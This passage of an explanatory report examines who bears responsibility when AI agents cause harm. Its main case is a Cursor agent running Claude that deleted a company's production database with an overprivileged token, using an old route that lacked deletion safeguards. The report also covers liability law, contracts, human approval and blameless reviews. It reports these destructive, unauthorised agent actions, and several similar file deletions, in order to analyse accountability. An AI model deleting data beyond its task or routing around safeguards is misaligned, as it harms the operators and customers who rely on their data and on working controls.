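| PocketOS | Principal and operator | Which tokens the agent could find |
| Anysphere | Developer of Cursor, the agent product | The product's safeguards against destructive commands |
| Anthropic | Developer of the model, Claude Opus 4.6 | How the model was trained to behave |
| Railway | Owner of the platform | What the token allowed, and whether a deletion could be undone |

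Several published accounts confuse these parties. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor. ABC News described Cursor as Railway's editor in Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, said that the agent used an AWS key. However, Cursor's *Terms of Service* name Anysphere as the maker, and Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token. (SpaceX has since acquired Cursor, as a headline on Stratechery's *Anysphere* page notes.)

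Crane and Railway disagreed about the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and said Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. He complained that every Railway token had full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replied that this token had the widest of four levels of access, but conceded that Railway had not made the right choice obvious. The narrower tokens restrict which projects a program can reach. Abdelwahab does not mention one that allows domain changes but forbids deletions, so a token limited to the live project might still have been able to delete that project's data.

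Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed, and Railway for deleting the volume without confirmation and storing backups in that same volume. In *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* (2026), the blogger genxjamerican objected that this left out Crane's own part. Crane later told critics that PocketOS had "owned" its mistake of keeping a production key on a computer, according to PC Gamer's *Here we go again*. But he compared the missing safeguards to airbags a driver has paid for that turn out not to exist.

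Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, attributed the loss to a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token. He also acknowledged that the agent had used an old route into Railway's system that lacked the delayed deletion available elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that Cursor and Anthropic were not known to have addressed their part in the incident.

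Railway did the main repair, restoring the data about two days after the deletion and within 30 minutes of Cooper speaking to Crane. The backups had only appeared to be gone, and Railway also keeps separate copies offsite. It then changed its system so that deletions by this route can be undone for 48 hours.

By then, Crane had spent the weekend rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Businesses had no record of the renters who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS and its customers therefore bore the consequences of the disruption. Crane said he had contacted lawyers, but none of these accounts mentions a lawsuit or any compensation.

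### What the contracts leave to the customer

Standard contracts in this industry put most of the risk on the customer. Cursor's terms make users "solely responsible" for the effects of commands they let the product run without review. The terms also cap Anysphere's total liability at $100 or the previous six months' fees, whichever is greater, so a customer paying $20 a month could recover at most $120. If a company has negotiated a separate master agreement, that agreement applies instead.

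Railway's *Customer Agreement* excludes liability for lost data and limits other claims to twelve months' fees. These limits do not apply to gross negligence, so a customer in PocketOS's position might argue that deleting data immediately and without confirmation was grossly negligent. It is not known whether PocketOS had signed this agreement. Anthropic's terms make users of its services responsible for all actions its models take for them, though those terms may not cover someone who uses a model through Cursor.

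The car rental businesses had not agreed to Cursor's terms, so the $100 limit would not normally bind them. But they would need a legal basis for suing a company they had no contract with. Their more obvious claim would be against PocketOS, which would then have to recover what it could from its suppliers under these limits.

### Why an apology is not accountability

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it replied that it had guessed without checking and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as a confession "on the record, in writing", and many headlines featured it. Other agents have produced similar apologies. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported one from a Claude Code agent that had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Another agent told a law professor that it had deleted his files through its own carelessness, according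 to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the current conversation, and that models tend to please the user. An angry question about a deleted database tends to prompt an apology. An investigator could still use the log to check parts of the reply, such as the agent's statement that it had not read Railway's documentation.

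Accountability also requires someone to bear the consequences, and an agent has nothing to lose. Only changes by people, such as Railway's 48-hour delay, made the incident less likely to happen again.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to identify anyone who is morally responsible for the result. He argued that individuals should answer for their own contributions, judged by what they did and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming the person at the top, because this ignores what that person could know or control, and he rejected blaming the whole organisation because it lets each member escape responsibility.

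The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish identified a different error in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which early accounts blamed the operators. A valve was stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because of a control room light that showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

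Suppose an employee called Dana supervises twenty agents, and one of them deletes a customer table after she approves the command. If each agent makes two tool calls a minute, she has 1.5 seconds to review each call. If the software asks for her approval on only one call in twenty, she still receives two requests a minute. If she needs 30 seconds to judge each request properly, she has to review requests all day without a break.

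Many people contributed to this loss. A manager decided that one employee could supervise twenty agents, an engineer gave the agents permission to delete tables, and a developer designed an approval screen that showed the command but not what depended on the table. Thompson's approach would be to examine each contribution. An organisation in a hurry is more likely to blame Dana alone, because the log shows her name and when she approved the command.

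Better attribution can make this worse. If a company's register lists Dana as the person responsible for all twenty instances, every harmful action will be traced to her, while the manager's decision about her workload may not appear in any log. A fair inquiry would ask whether she had the information, time and authority to stop the deletion. She might have had all three, for example if the command was plainly dangerous and she could have paused the agents, and in that case she may bear some of the blame.

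Crane fits the pattern only in part. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from an accountants' institute, says he was monitoring the agent and could do nothing to stop it. The deletion took nine seconds, which is too little time to expect anyone to intervene. But he also ran the company that chose the product and stored the token, so he had more control before the incident than an employee like Dana would have had.

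Companies can also use approval settings to shift responsibility. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user who had lost data in another incident was asked whether the agent's commands had been set to run automatically. This is a reasonable question when looking for the fault, but under Cursor's terms the answer can also determine who bears the loss.

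### Agents in law, and California's AB 316

No legal system discussed here treats an AI agent as a person who can be sued. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but in 2020 it stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

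A Canadian tribunal reached a similar conclusion in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about refunds for bereavement travel. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

A subtler defence is that the agent acted so independently that its decision broke the chain of causation between the defendant's conduct and the harm. California removed this defence in AB 316 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

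The word "used" covers operators as well as developers. Crane wrote that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative", but PocketOS could not rely on that as a defence if a car rental business sued it under California law, and neither could Anysphere or Anthropic.

None of them is automatically liable. The business would have to prove each part of its claim, which for negligence means a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damage. Defendants may dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that someone else was at fault.

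TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the bill would create *strict liability*, meaning liability without fault. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the bill's final version, records this objection. By then, the Senate had amended the bill to state explicitly that the other defences remain, which answers most of TechNet's concern.

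The law's effect is also uncertain. The Assembly's analysis says that nobody had tested the autonomy defence in court, while the law firm Baker Botts says that some developers had tried to use it. Both accounts may be true if no court had ruled on the defence. Courts will also have to separate this forbidden defence from the permitted argument about foreseeability, since a defendant may say that nobody could have foreseen the harm because the agent acted on its own.

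AB 316 stops a company from blaming its own agent, but it leaves in place the arguments that matter most when agents clash. A company can still argue that another company's agent made the destructive write, or that the platform should have rejected it. The law does not help a court divide responsibility among several operators.

### European rules on products and logs

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. It expressly includes software, even software that customers use over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

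Suppose a private user asks an agent to tidy her photo collection while a separate synchronisation program is updating the same folder. The two programs clash and her family photos disappear. She sues the companies that made them:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as their logs, subject to protection for trade secrets.
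2. If a company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the court presumes that its product was defective.
3. If a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she can succeed by showing that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.
5. The companies may rebut any of these presumptions. If both are liable for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from either.

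These rules help most when the evidence exists but the company holds it. They are less useful if nobody recorded what each program had read. It may also be unclear whether either product was defective, since each might have worked as its maker intended. However, the directive requires courts assessing a product to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used alongside it. The user could therefore argue that a program likely to share a folder with others should check for changes before it overwrites or deletes anything.

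The directive would not help PocketOS, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes data used for professional purposes. For individuals, it overrides contractual limits such as Cursor's $100 cap. It applies to manufacturers and certain sellers, not to a company that merely operates an agent. Businesses must rely on contracts and national negligence law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

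Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. According to a July 2026 report in The National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect that month, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

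The Act does not list ordinary coding agents as high-risk systems, so it would probably not have required PocketOS to log anything. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 sets out the purposes of logging, including identifying risks and monitoring operation, but gives no general list of fields to record. A system might comply without recording which version of a file an agent had read.

### Two companies and one lost record

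Suppose a retailer keeps its orders in a database that agents from a warehouse company and a courier company can both change. One of the agents deletes an order, and the retailer loses $60,000. Both agents logged in with the same token, so the log shows the deletion but not which agent made it.

A claimant in a civil case must normally show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If the two agents are equally likely to have deleted the order, the probability for each company is 50%, which is not enough. The retailer would lose against both, although one of them certainly caused the loss.

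The California Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters fired at a quail at about the same time, toward their companion, Charles Summers. A pellet hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The court held that both hunters had been negligent and that it was unfair to make Summers prove which one had hit him. Each hunter was liable for the whole injury unless he could show that he had not caused it. Lawyers call this *alternative liability*. Section 830 of the German Civil Code contains a similar rule.

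If the rule applies to the warehouse and the courier, they have *joint and several liability*, so the retailer can collect the full amount from either. Whichever company pays can ask the other for its share. The table assumes the two companies split the cost equally.

| Situation | Warehouse pays | Courier pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability, both can pay | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
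| Joint liability, courier is bankrupt | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Each liable only for its own share, courier is bankrupt | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Joint liability, retailer 20% at fault, both can pay | $24,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 |

The rule requires both companies to have been negligent. The hunters were careless because both fired towards Summers, but running an agent on a shared database is not careless in itself. The retailer might succeed by showing that each company had let its agent delete orders when the agent only needed to read them. If the courier had a good reason to allow deletions and had taken proper precautions, only the warehouse was negligent. The retailer could then again show only a 50% chance that the warehouse's agent deleted the order.

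A court might not need the Summers rule to decide a case about a race. Only one hunter's pellet hit Summers's eye, but two agents can destroy data together, as when each deletes one of the last two backups. Both deletions are necessary for the loss, so the court would ask whether either company was negligent, and by how much, rather than which one caused it.

The comparison also becomes weaker as the number of suspects grows. If twenty companies shared the token, each would have a 5% chance of being the culprit, and making each liable for everything would be harsh. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court faced about 200 possible makers of a harmful drug. It declined to apply the *Summers* rule and instead let claimants recover from manufacturers in proportion to their market share. Market share has no obvious equivalent for agents, because a company whose agent makes 90%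 of the writes might cause very little of the risk if those writes are all harmless additions. If the token were stolen, the culprit also might not be among the companies in court.

In one respect, the case for shifting the burden is stronger here than it was against the hunters. The warehouse and the courier could have logged their agents' tool calls, while the hunters had no practical way to record where each pellet went. Requiring each company to prove that it did not delete the order gives both a reason to keep records that a court will believe. But if the retailer issued the shared token, it helped create the uncertainty, whereas Summers did nothing to hide who shot him. A court might then reduce the retailer's compensation or refuse to shift the burden.

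Courts also often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, a restriction that does not apply to physical harm such as an injured eye. The companies can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance how to divide a loss that nobody can trace. The contract could also require separate credentials and specify who keeps the logs.

### Owners, approvals and reviews

Most losses inside a single company never reach a court, so the company's own rules determine who has to respond. A common rule is that every agent has a named owner who can explain its task and stop it. This works well when one agent misbehaves, but when two agents clash, both owners may truthfully say that their agent did its job.

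A named owner for each shared resource is more useful in that case. The owner of a database can decide which agents may write to it, require version checks and make conflicting tasks wait. The trial deployment on the bad image might have been avoided if one person had known about both the repair and the trial. The main objection is that ownership can be nominal. An owner who cannot refuse access to another department's agents takes the blame for failures they had no power to prevent, and a register of owners soon becomes misleading if nobody updates it when people leave.

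Companies can also require a person to approve irreversible actions. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message to the customer, because a model can disobey its system prompt. Railway's documentation now describes a command for deleting files that does not run when an AI agent calls it. This protection works only if the software detects the agent, and it covers only that command. The PocketOS agent had already avoided the dashboard's safeguards by using another route.

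Approval easily becomes routine, as Fisher and Galluzzo warn. Article 14 of the AI Act addresses this by requiring that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the habit of relying too much on a machine's output. But awareness does little for a reviewer who has 30 seconds per request, and requiring approval only for a few serious actions would probably help more.

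Waiting for approval can also cause the fault it is meant to prevent, because the data may change in the meantime. The software therefore has to check the data again after approval and before acting. Two managers could also each approve deleting one of the last two backups, unless both requests go to the same person or the software itself checks that at least one backup will remain.

Making actions reversible reduces the number that need approval. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that a new 48-hour delay prevents an agent from wiping out data with one request. But someone has to notice the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon, the delay ends on Sunday afternoon, when a small company may have nobody at work. A longer delay would be safer, but it would use more storage and keep personal data longer, including data that a customer may have asked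 the company to erase.

Many software companies hold a *blameless review* after an incident. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends that reviewers assume everyone acted with good intentions on the information they had, and look for faults in the system. People who do not fear punishment are more likely to admit what they did. This approach also suits race conditions because there may be no individual error. A review of Dana's case could examine her workload and the approval screen without first deciding whether she should lose her job.

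Critics worry that nobody will answer for anything if every failure is blamed on the system. A company can partly answer this objection by giving each remedy an owner and a deadline, and by dealing separately with recklessness or deliberate harm. The review should also cover senior people's decisions, as genxjamerican argues in Crane's case. Candour is harder to protect when an outsider has lost money. A written admission that the company knew its agents shared a token would help engineers fix the problem, but the retailer's lawyers may be able to obtain it and use it to prove negligence.
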